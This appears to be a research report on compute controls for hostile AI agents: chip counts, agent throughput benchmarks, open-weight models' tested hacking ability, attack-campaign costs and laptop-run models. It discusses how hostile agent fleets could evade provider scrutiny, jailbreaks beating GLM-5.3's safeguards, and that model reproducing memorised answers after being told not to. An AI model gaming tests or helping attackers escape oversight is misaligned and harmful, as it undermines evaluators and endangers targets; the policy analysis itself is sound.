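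The token usage of 10,000 hostile agents would not look unusual next to that of a large company. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If one token in 26 was output, as the analysis assumes, Meta's usage produced about as much text as 25,000 agents writing nonstop at 35 tokens per second. Detecting 10,000 hostile agents would therefore require examining customers individually and knowing roughly what each of them does. An unknown company that wants 2,400 of the newest chips might well attract questions, but one that wants 60 probably wouldn't.

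The rate of 35 tokens per second is a standard for paying customers, and a criminal's unattended agents don't have to meet it. At 10 tokens per second, the same rack could run up to 3.5 times as many agents if it had enough memory, but each would do proportionately less work.

### Tests that replay real agents' work

The Epoch model treats every request as a single exchange in which the rack reads the whole input and writes 1,000 tokens. Agents instead work over many turns. A coding agent may go through hundreds, each adding a file, a command's output or a few lines of reasoning to a context that is otherwise unchanged.

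In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware, introduced a benchmark that imitates this pattern (*First results from AA-AgentPerf*). The firm recorded sessions in which three open-weight models resolved issues in public code repositories (*AA-AgentPerf Methodology*), and the benchmark replays them on the hardware being tested. Sessions run up to 200 turns, and the input to each turn ranges from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, with a mean of 27,000. Outputs are short, with a median of about 150 tokens (*AA-AgentPerf*). Instead of running the agents' tools, the benchmark inserts a pause drawn from real tool-call times, typically about a second.

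The June version of AgentPerf doubled the number of simultaneous agents until the system missed a service target, then searched for the largest number it could sustain. For the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the easiest target required three-quarters of requests to run at 20 tokens per second or faster and 95% to start answering within 10 seconds. Harder targets required 60 and 180 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis divided the number of agents by the power the chips drew under load to get its headline measure, agents per megawatt. That power figure excludes ordinary processors, networking and cooling, so a megawatt supplied to a data center would support fewer agents.

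NVIDIA announced that its GB300 racks ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, a chip from its previous generation. NVIDIA gives the absolute numbers in a separate technical post:

| | GB300 rack | H200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per megawatt | 61,400 | 2,600 | 24 |
| Agents per chip | 57.5 | 1.4 | 41 |

The ratios come from dividing the published figures. The ratio of 24 for agents per megawatt is higher than the announced maximum of 20, and neither post explains the difference. The service level is also unclear, because NVIDIA labels these results as 30 tokens per second and lists targets of 30, 100 and 300, while Artificial Analysis published targets of 20, 60 and 180. *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026), a trade article, gives 91,507 agents per megawatt for the GB300 at 20 tokens per second. Multiplying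 agents per megawatt by speed gives about 1.8 million tokens per second per megawatt for both this figure and NVIDIA's, so the two could well describe the same machine at different speeds. The figures are good enough for order-of-magnitude estimates.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that different companies set up the machines. Nvidia's engineers submitted the GB300 configuration, while Artificial Analysis built the H200 configuration and warned that it might have more room for improvement. Tuning can matter a lot. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* describes a week in August 2026 when software updates alone changed which of two rival chips gave better value on that model. Some of the 20-fold advantage therefore reflects Nvidia's effort on its own product, though how much is hard to say.

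At the published rates, running 10,000 agents takes about 174 GB300 chips drawing 160 kilowatts, or about 7,100 H200s drawing nearly 4 megawatts. Someone restricted to older hardware therefore needs a far larger and more visible installation to run the same number of agents, at least until software for older chips improves.

### What stored context changes

AgentPerf's 174 chips are close to the 200 that the Epoch model gives for 25,000-token requests, but much of the agreement is luck. In the Epoch model, the rack processes 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 it generates. A typical turn in AgentPerf generates only about 150 tokens from a similar amount of input, so a system that reprocessed all the input each turn would process several times as many input tokens per output token. DeepSeek V4 Pro is also larger than Kimi K2.6, using about 49 billion parameters per token compared with 32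 billion. The system makes up for these differences by keeping the KV cache from earlier turns and processing only the new tokens. Pauses for tools also help, because a waiting agent needs memory but no computation.

The saving grows with the length of the context. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a benchmark that SemiAnalysis built from 393 anonymized sessions of its staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These sessions are much longer than AgentPerf's. In the DeepSeek runs, the median input was 88,000 tokens, one input in ten exceeded 272,000, and the median output was 413 tokens. Nearly all of each input repeated what the model had already processed.

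In one of the tests, a server with eight B300 chips ran 384 of these sessions at once, or 48 per chip, compared with about four agents per chip in the Epoch model at 128,000 tokens. In the test, 91% of the input the server needed was already stored in the chips' fast memory and another 1% in ordinary memory. The test set no minimum speed for each session, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the large gap suggests the estimate of 34 racks for 10,000 agents is too high for an operator who manages stored context well.

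Memory gives a lower bound on the number of chips needed. According to Epoch AI, Kimi K2.6 needs 280 MB of cache for 8,000 tokens, or 35 kilobytes per token, so an agent with 128,000 tokens of context occupies about 4.5 GB. A GB200 rack has 13.4 TB of fast memory. The weights take up 500 GB, which leaves room for about 2,900 such agents, roughly ten times the modeled number that the rack can serve when it processes every input from scratch. Ten thousand such agents would then need at least 3.5 racks, or 250 chips, unless the operator moved the caches of paused agents into slower memory. The realistic requirement is probably between 250 and 2,400 chips, and closer to 250 for a skilled operator.

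The operator's skill also affects how many agents the hardware can run. In another of Quilici and colleagues' tests, on a model called MiniMax M3, the system could have reused 96% of its input but reused only 29%. Requests kept going to chips that didn't hold their session, and each mistake meant recomputing hundreds of thousands of tokens. A gang with stolen server access might have the same problem, but this isn't a reliable barrier, because the people who fix such problems mostly publish the fixes. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 improvements to shared serving software that developers made using their benchmark as a guide, within months of its first use.

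All this makes the number of chips a poor guide to the number of agents. Suppose, for illustration, that providers had to look into any customer renting 1,000 AI chips. The table shows how many agents such a customer could run in the cases above.

| Basis | Agents on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|
| Epoch model, GB200 and GB300, 8,000 tokens | 165,000 |
| AgentPerf, GB300 | 57,500 |
| Epoch model, GB200 and GB300, 25,000 tokens | 50,000 |
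| Epoch model, GB200 and GB300, 128,000 tokens | 4,100 |
| AgentPerf, H200 | 1,400 |

With open-weight models of this size, such a rule would catch a population of several hundred thousand agents on one provider's chips almost regardless of the details. It would catch 10,000 agents only if they ran on old chips or used new ones inefficiently, and it would always miss 1,000. Lowering the threshold to 100 chips would catch most populations of 10,000, but also many ordinary businesses. A threshold that accounted for chip type would work better than a plain count, since one GB300 can run as many agents in AgentPerf as 41 H200s.

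### How a fixed cap loses its force

Regulators usually measure compute by arithmetic speed, often in H100-equivalents. This understates how well newer chips can run agents, because memory and the connections between chips limit agents at least as much as arithmetic does. *Inference Performance Index* (Li 2026), a report for Epoch AI, therefore rates chips on all three. In November, Li's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* combined the index with sales data and found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute, measured in 8-bit arithmetic, had grown 2.6-fold.

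The average unit of compute therefore supported about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. If a cap in H100-equivalents limited a group to 10,000 agents, and the group's chips improved in step with the world's, the same cap would allow nearly 18,000 agents after one year at that rate and about 31,000 after two. If the group instead kept a constant share of the world's chips, for example because a constant share escaped control, its population would grow with total capacity, to 46,000 after one year and more than 200,000 after two. These figures illustrate how quickly a cap can become less restrictive, but they are not forecasts, because one year's growth is weak evidence of a trend. Epoch AI's May model projected slower growth in total capacity, at 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and context length.

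The next generation of hardware may bring another large gain. NVIDIA measured its new Vera Rubin racks on the AgentX workload and reported up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300, at 160 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result. Older systems can serve few users at that speed, so the gain for slow background agents is probably smaller.

A group banned from buying new chips would miss these hardware gains but would still benefit from better software and from models that do the same work with less compute. When Artificial Analysis published its first results, better configurations for DeepSeek V4 Pro were appearing almost daily.

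As models get larger, the same chips can run fewer agents. Kimi K3 is too big for a single server of B200 chips, and Quilici and colleagues found that Nvidia's older Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, can barely serve it to agents. So a group with a fixed stock of old chips can run more and more copies of last year's model over time, but may not be able to run many copies of this year's. Whether the cap still protects anyone depends on whether last year's model is capable enough to cause the harm in question.

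The number of agents that a given supply of chips can run depends heavily on the model. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) projects how many chips manufacturers could build from 2025 through 2027, given the supply of high-bandwidth memory, and multiplies that by the number of agents per chip. These chips could run about 1.9 billion agents at once on DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only tens to hundreds of millions on the most capable models available in October 2026. These totals may be reached later than projected, because data centers may take longer to install the chips than factories take to make them. If 1.9 billion agents were running, 10,000 hostile ones would be about one in 190,000.

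### Who owns the chips and who uses them

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Installation takes time, so the equivalent of between 12 and 16 million H100s was probably in operation. Nvidia designed the chips that provide more than 60% of the compute in Epoch AI's sales data, and Google and Amazon designed much of the rest.

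Ownership of AI compute is fairly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's total and Meta about a tenth. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist company CoreWeave rent chips to others on a large scale. AI compute is even more concentrated by location. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports, based on customs and production records, that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

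The picture of who uses the chips is different. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, covering research, training and inference:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
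| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The middle estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the world's operating compute if 16 million were running and about half if only 12 million were. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller AI companies, open-weight models, image and video generation, scientific work, and the systems that choose what people see on services like Instagram. A safety agreement among the five developers would therefore probably leave out most of the world's AI compute, including the compute on which most people run open-weight models.

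The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes both outside customers and companies that use Google's own models. Control can also change hands quickly. In 2026, xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A rule that applies to chip owners still covers the hardware after a deal like this, whoever the tenant is. This makes it more practical to control compute through owners than through AI developers, provided the owners can find out what their tenants are doing.

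Market conditions may make it slightly harder for hostile operators to rent compute for a while. Epoch AI reported in May that rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% during the year as OpenAI and Anthropic bought up capacity. If those two kept growing a third faster than the industry as a whole, their combined share would go from 20% to about 80% within five years, leaving less compute for anyone else to rent. But an operator who needs only a few hundred chips can outbid ordinary customers for them.

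The total amount of AI compute is a bigger obstacle to control than the number of owners. If controls covered 99% of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, the other 1% would be 200,000 H100-equivalents. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so at AgentPerf's rate of 1.4 agents per H200, the uncontrolled compute could run about 280,000 agents, or far more if it consisted of newer chips. Limiting hostile populations to tens of thousands of agents would therefore require controls on almost all AI compute. Keeping them small relative to the number of agents that lawful users can run would require much less coverage, because with similar hardware and models, 1% of the compute supports only about 1% of the agents.

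## How much computing power harmful tasks need in tests

The number of agents a group can run matters only if those agents can do harm. To test this, researchers give a model a harmful task in a controlled setting, limit how many tokens it can use, and record how far it gets. In 2026, one attempt to break into a simulated company network with an open-weight model cost under $50, and one working attack on a real web browser cost about $1,000. Nearly all the published costs are for hacking, where testers can run an attack to see whether it works.

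### Short tasks and a long attack

The most detailed figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Its two-part study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with earlier closed models.

One part has 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software or breaking encryption. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would typically need.

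| Level | Experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones. The lag therefore doesn't seem to depend much on the token budget.

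The other part is a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 computers in four sections. An attack on it takes 32 steps in sequence, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to plan and carry out the rest by itself. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. Most of those tokens are presumably context that the model rereads at every turn, as in the coding sessions described earlier.

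AISI plots the average number of completed steps against the tokens spent. A model's curve rises where more compute helps it complete more steps and goes flat where it doesn't. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

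Up to step 11, GLM-5.2 used compute as efficiently as the best closed models. After that, the model's ability limited its progress, and a user with ten times the budget would probably have got little further. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or lost track of a long plan. How long the barrier would last depends on the cause, because a person could help a model past one hard step, whereas trouble with long plans might call for better agent software or a better model. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so its results probably understate their ability slightly.

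### Kimi K3 on the same network

A better open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, came out within weeks. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it on the same network just before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. One of its ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the other nine averaged about 15. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable finished the attack in six and seven runs out of ten.

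K3 got further on the same token budget, though it needs a bigger machine to produce each token. A compute limit that looks adequate for one model can therefore fail when the next one comes out, even if nobody gets more chips.

One success in ten runs is a very rough measure of reliability. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 0.3% to 45%, so an attacker facing an identical network would need between 2 and 400 runs on average for one success. The assessment gives no price for K3, but at the $85 that AISI estimates for a run with Opus, 400 runs would cost $34,000.

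Real networks are harder to attack than "The Last Ones", and the differences could matter more than the price. The simulated network has no active defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Its designers also built a path through it, which a real company's network may not have. AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once somebody gives it access and tells it to. Repeated attempts also work much better in the simulation because the network resets after each failure, while a real company that notices one attempt may well block the next.

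Testers also have few of these simulated networks, which they call ranges. AISI had only two in May, so it treats its range results as weaker evidence than results from its narrow tasks. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from Anthropic, was the first model to complete both, finishing the harder one in 3 of 10 attempts. The security firm Irregular has a larger set. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), Irregular found that GLM-5.3, released in August, completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had seen from an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, but the tests weren't identical.

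### Writing exploits

An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. The public benchmark ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. It gives a model the flawed version and the fix, then scores how powerful an exploit the model can build. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. On a separate set of difficult hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39%, while the three closed models solved 48% to 71%. Across all its hacking tests, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, which agrees with AISI's finding on narrow tasks.

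In the joint assessment, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, on any of the 41 flaws. The strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws.

In July, AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its measured lag whether open-weight models would soon repeat the jump in ability that Mythos Preview had made in April. GLM-5.3 nearly did so in August at building exploits. AsiaOne reports that it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 14% for Mythos. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such comparisons because it sells closed models, but GLM-5.3 was also the most capable open-weight model for hacking in the American government's tests. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues,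 2026) also found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

Estimates of the lag in hacking ability now cover several models and methods:

| Tester | Open-weight model | Kind of test | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow tasks | 5 months |
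| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several benchmarks combined | About 4 months |
| CAISI's parent agency, in AsiaOne | GLM-5.3 | Hacking tasks | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Several benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months |

Four to seven months is a reasonable summary for hacking, with long attacks probably toward the upper end. The two figures for GLM-5.3 differ by more than two months, so a change of a month or two between releases means little.

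When a benchmark uses old flaws, the model may have seen them, or even exploits for them, during training. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, which let it reach correct answers without working them out. Testing on software newer than the model avoids this problem.

### An attack on current software for about $1,000

Epoch AI ran such a test in the fall of 2026. Developers of open-source browsers publish security fixes in their code before the corrected version reaches users, and an attacker who reads the fix can work out the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes giving GLM-5.3 this task for Firefox. Epoch AI gave the model only information that was public when each version came out and allowed it up to 48 hours.

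GLM-5.3 built a working attack against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack was a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. Each cost about $1,000 in compute, and the fastest took 12 hours. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model refused a request or blocked the work, which the team had described as a security exercise.

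In March, seven months earlier, the same kind of work had cost more and produced less. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts by Opus 4.6 to exploit Firefox flaws. Two succeeded, but only on a test version with some of the browser's main protections removed. Anthropic later reported that Mythos Preview had turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes into working exploits. GLM-5.3 made comparable work possible for anyone who could download the model or pay for access to it.

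The $1,000 excludes preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early experiments and building a realistic test environment, or at least $17,000 for each version attacked. An experienced attacker might need less preparation, and a beginner might never manage it. Preparation is mostly a one-time expense, so attacking every weekly release for a year, at $1,000 each, would add only $52,000.

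Success also depended partly on luck, because the attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox all needed a second flaw that its maker, Mozilla, didn't yet know about. Epoch AI reported the flaw, and Mozilla fixed it on October 27. The next attack may therefore need more computing power, at least until a model finds another such flaw.

The team spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome without success, though they don't regard this as strong evidence that better instructions or a newer model would fail too. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Sean Heelan (2026) had models write exploits for a small program that runs website code. Heelan had already cautioned that the equivalent parts of Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times larger and more complex, and that nobody could be sure of the result without using the tokens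 to try.

A much cheaper Chrome result is hard to interpret. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026), an automated news summary, says a smaller version of GLM-5.3 built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 in Anthropic's tests. If that is right, the task was probably much easier, since exploit tests often supply a known flaw and target one component. A single price for "hacking a browser" can therefore be wrong by a factor of thousands when applied to a different task.

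The Firefox result is a serious problem for compute controls because an attacker needs to succeed only once, rather than use more compute to do more harm. Firefox has about 200 million users. Once the malicious page exists, it can attack any number of visitors who haven't updated their browser, and serving the page takes no AI chips. Spending $1,000 over 12 to 48 hours works out to $21 to $83 an hour. A cap that low on rented compute would stop ordinary software companies from using coding agents.

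Slowing the attacker down would help here, however, because the attack stops working once users get the update. If the work took ten times as long, the fastest attack would take five days and a 48-hour one would take 20 days, far longer than the week between releases. But a limit strict enough to cause that delay would have to apply to individual users with very small budgets. Browser makers can get the same benefit by delivering fixes sooner, and both Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week.

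### From one attempt to ten thousand

AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the prices developers advertised in July. Larger campaigns would cost multiples of these amounts.

| Runs | Tokens | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | $46 | $1.19 |
| 100 | 10 billion | $4,600 | $119 |
| 10,000 | 1 trillion | $460,000 | $11,900 |
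| 1,000,000 | 100 trillion | $46 million | $1.19 million |

Almost anyone can afford a single run. Ten thousand runs with GLM-5.2 cost about as much as a house, but the number of tokens isn't unusual for a large company. At the reported rate, Meta's employees use a trillion tokens in about half a day.

What an attacker gets for $460,000 depends on the shape of the curves. If GLM-5.2 stalls near step 11 every time, 10,000 runs produce 10,000 unfinished attacks. Some of those might still do damage, since an intruder can steal data before controlling the whole network, but more runs don't give the model the ability it lacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro is almost 40 times cheaper per run but stalls even earlier, so running it 40 times is a poor substitute for one run of a better model.

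However, a cheap model does save money on tasks within its ability. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents. In the same comparison between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, Opus cost $15.17 and GLM cost $6.12. A criminal group could use a cheap model for routine work and an expensive one for the hard steps, which would bring the cost of a campaign well below $46 per target.

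A model that completes only some of its attacks can still be worth running. Suppose K3 costs $85 per run and completes one attack in ten against networks as weak as AISI's. Ten thousand runs against different targets would cost $850,000 and produce about 1,000 complete intrusions, at $850 each. A human expert would need about 20 hours for each intrusion, so the attacker would pay the equivalent of $42.50 per hour of expert work. The attacker would break even if intrusions earned $850 on average, for example if one victim in a hundred paid $85,000.

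A state would hardly notice such a sum. For an established criminal group, it is an investment that can be made in stages. The group could buy 100 runs for $8,500, see how many succeed, and pay for the next batch out of the proceeds. A beginner without savings could start the same way with fewer runs. Money is therefore a weak barrier to anyone whose attacks are profitable. It is a stronger barrier to someone whose success rate against defended networks is far below one in ten, because each success takes more runs. At one success in a thousand runs, each intrusion costs $85,000.

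These are list prices, which may differ a good deal from the cost of the compute. A developer may charge less than its costs to win customers, or more to make a profit. AISI didn't buy its runs from the developers, so it describes the figures for the open-weight models as estimates. More importantly, list prices are based on batching, so someone running a private copy could pay far more than $46 for a single run, though perhaps not per run if they did 10,000.

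Those 10,000 runs would require few chips. If one token in 26 is output, as Epoch AI assumed for Meta, each run writes about 3.8 million tokens, which takes 36 hours at 30 tokens per second. Completing 10,000 runs in a month would therefore require about 500 agents running at once. At the AgentPerf rates for DeepSeek V4 Pro, that takes about nine GB300 chips or 350 of the older H200s. The estimate ignores pauses while tools run, and K3 would need more hardware, so the actual number could be several times higher. Even then, a campaign using GB300s would stay well below the 1,000-chip threshold considered earlier.

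Criminals might also avoid running the hardware themselves. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe predicts an underground market in which some criminals host open-weight models and sell access to others, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. Such a service could batch its customers' requests, bringing the price per run closer to the advertised price. It would also concentrate the hardware in fewer places, giving investigators a larger target.

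There is little sign so far that low prices have led to many more attacks on ordinary people. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes polls from June and September 2026 that found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is weak reassurance, because the second poll came only weeks after the release of GLM-5.3 and a poll of individuals would miss most attacks on companies.

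### Biology and chemistry

The few good answers that might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon take very little compute. A hundred questions at 100,000 tokens each come to 10 million tokens, a tenth of what a single run on AISI's network uses. Someone who used a million tokens a day for eight weeks would need only 56 million. No limit on data-center compute could plausibly be strict enough to prevent such use, so the danger depends on how much answers can help a person who lacks training, equipment or materials.

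Models already have much of the relevant knowledge. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) presents questions about practical problems in virus laboratories that are hard to answer by searching the internet. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 44%. Given how long downloadable models usually take to catch up, some can probably now do at least as well.

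*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial by the research group Active Site, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Four people in the group with AI (about 5%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five in the other group (about 7%). The group with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

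Even eight weeks of answers from mid-2025 models weren't enough for novices. The trial can't rule out a moderate benefit, because so few people in either group finished. Models have also improved a great deal since then, and a newer one might give better help when an experiment goes wrong. But it can't practice a technique for the user or speed up an experiment that takes days. A would-be attacker also needs suitable equipment and materials, and some suppliers check who is ordering genetic material and why. Public trials have focused less on chemical weapons, but similar obstacles apply. Governments restrict many of the ingredients, and toxic substances are dangerous to make.

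Safeguards in open-weight models add little protection, since users can remove them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. The test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so it can't show how much the answers would have helped an attacker.

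More compute would do little to overcome the practical obstacles. A model can propose a thousand solutions to a laboratory problem in an afternoon, but a person with one small laboratory can try only a few of them each week. Controls on materials and equipment apply at this stage no matter how few chips the person uses. They offer less protection against a trained biologist who already has a laboratory and may need only a few answers. Active Site's trial tested novices, so it provides almost no evidence about trained biologists.

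## What runs outside data centers

By late 2026, a good laptop could run one fairly capable agent around the clock, where no compute provider could see it, and two desktop computers could hold a trillion-parameter model. Personal machines are still poorly suited to running hundreds of agents, but a single agent on one is only about a year behind the frontier in ability.

### The lag on one gaming card

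In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that fit on one gaming card lagged the best models of any size by 6 to 12 months. The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500.

To decide which models counted, Epoch AI worked out how large a model the card can hold:

memory needed = weights + KV cache + software overhead

Epoch AI allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter for 4-bit weights, about 7 GB for 8,000 tokens of context and 2 GB for overhead. The card's 32 GB can therefore hold a model of about 40 billion parameters, while the limit for the previous card was 28 billion. Epoch AI then fitted one straight line to the best scores over time of models under this limit and another to the best scores of any model, and measured the average gap between the two lines.

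| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mix of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad academic knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' preferences between models' answers | 12.4 months |

OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024, and LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% seven months later.

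The first three rows aren't independent, because the index included the other two tests. LM Arena, which has no fixed set of questions to prepare for, gives the longest lag. That fits Epoch AI's warning that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

The allowance of 8,000 tokens is also small for an agent. Epoch AI noted that reasoning models were already averaging up to 20,000 tokens per answer, which would take about 16 GB of cache and leave room for only about 25 billion parameters. This problem has since eased because newer models need much less memory per token.

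### The same laptop, two years apart

Frontier models also grew over this period, so a lag behind them doesn't show how much personal machines have improved in absolute terms. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro at 5 tokens per second or more. The laptop's memory stayed at 128 GB, while its memory bandwidth rose by about half, from 400 to 614 GB per second.

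| Date | Model | Parameters (used per token) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 70 billion (all) | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 72 billion (all) | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion (all) | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 117 billion (5.1 billion) | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion (13 billion) | 47 |

The March 2025 entry is too low, because Qwen 2.5 72B was still available and scored higher. Epoch AI's data also include QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from that month, which scored almost twice as high as an earlier Qwen model of the same size on the index then in use. So progress was probably steadier than it appears in the table.

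The scores come from full-precision versions on hosted servers. A 4-bit copy on a laptop typically loses one to three points, and the more heavily compressed copy of DeepSeek V4 Flash loses somewhat more. *The LLM Time Machine* avoids this problem by testing models on the laptop itself. From September 2024 to April 2026, the best local model's score on MMLU-Pro rose from 71 to 86, its parameter count fell from 72 billion to 27 billion, and its speed on the same machine rose from 8 to 22 tokens per second.

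Mixture-of-experts designs explain part of the improvement. A laptop with 128 GB of memory can store a large model but can't read all of it quickly for every token. The older 70-billion-parameter models ran at 8 to 12 tokens per second on the laptop's 2024 version, compared with 40 to 60 for gpt-oss-120B, which uses only a small part of its weights for each token. Quantization made room for still larger models. The laptop copy of DeepSeek V4 Flash takes up 80.8 GB, or about 2.3 bits per parameter, because it stores most of the experts at roughly 2 bits and the more sensitive parts at 8.

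Better training seems to have mattered more than either. Qwen3.6 27B, which uses all its weights for every token and needs only ordinary 4-bit compression, scored 46, one point below DeepSeek V4 Flash. On GPQA-Diamond, models with around 30 billion parameters improved from 47% in September 2024 to 74% in July 2025, and Qwen3.5 27B reached 86% in early 2026.

Distillation accounts for some of this. In January 2025, DeepSeek used its large reasoning model R1 to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond. The ordinary Qwen model of that size had scored 47%.

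### Where personal hardware stood in late 2026

On public tests, the lag in 2026 looks much like Epoch AI's estimate from the year before. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) found that Qwen3.5 27B, released in February 2026, matched GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, six months after GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The smaller model was better at agent tasks, scoring 55 against 46, but far worse on a test that measures both factual knowledge and how well a model avoids making things up, scoring −42 against −10. Small models can store fewer facts, and longer reasoning can't make up for that.

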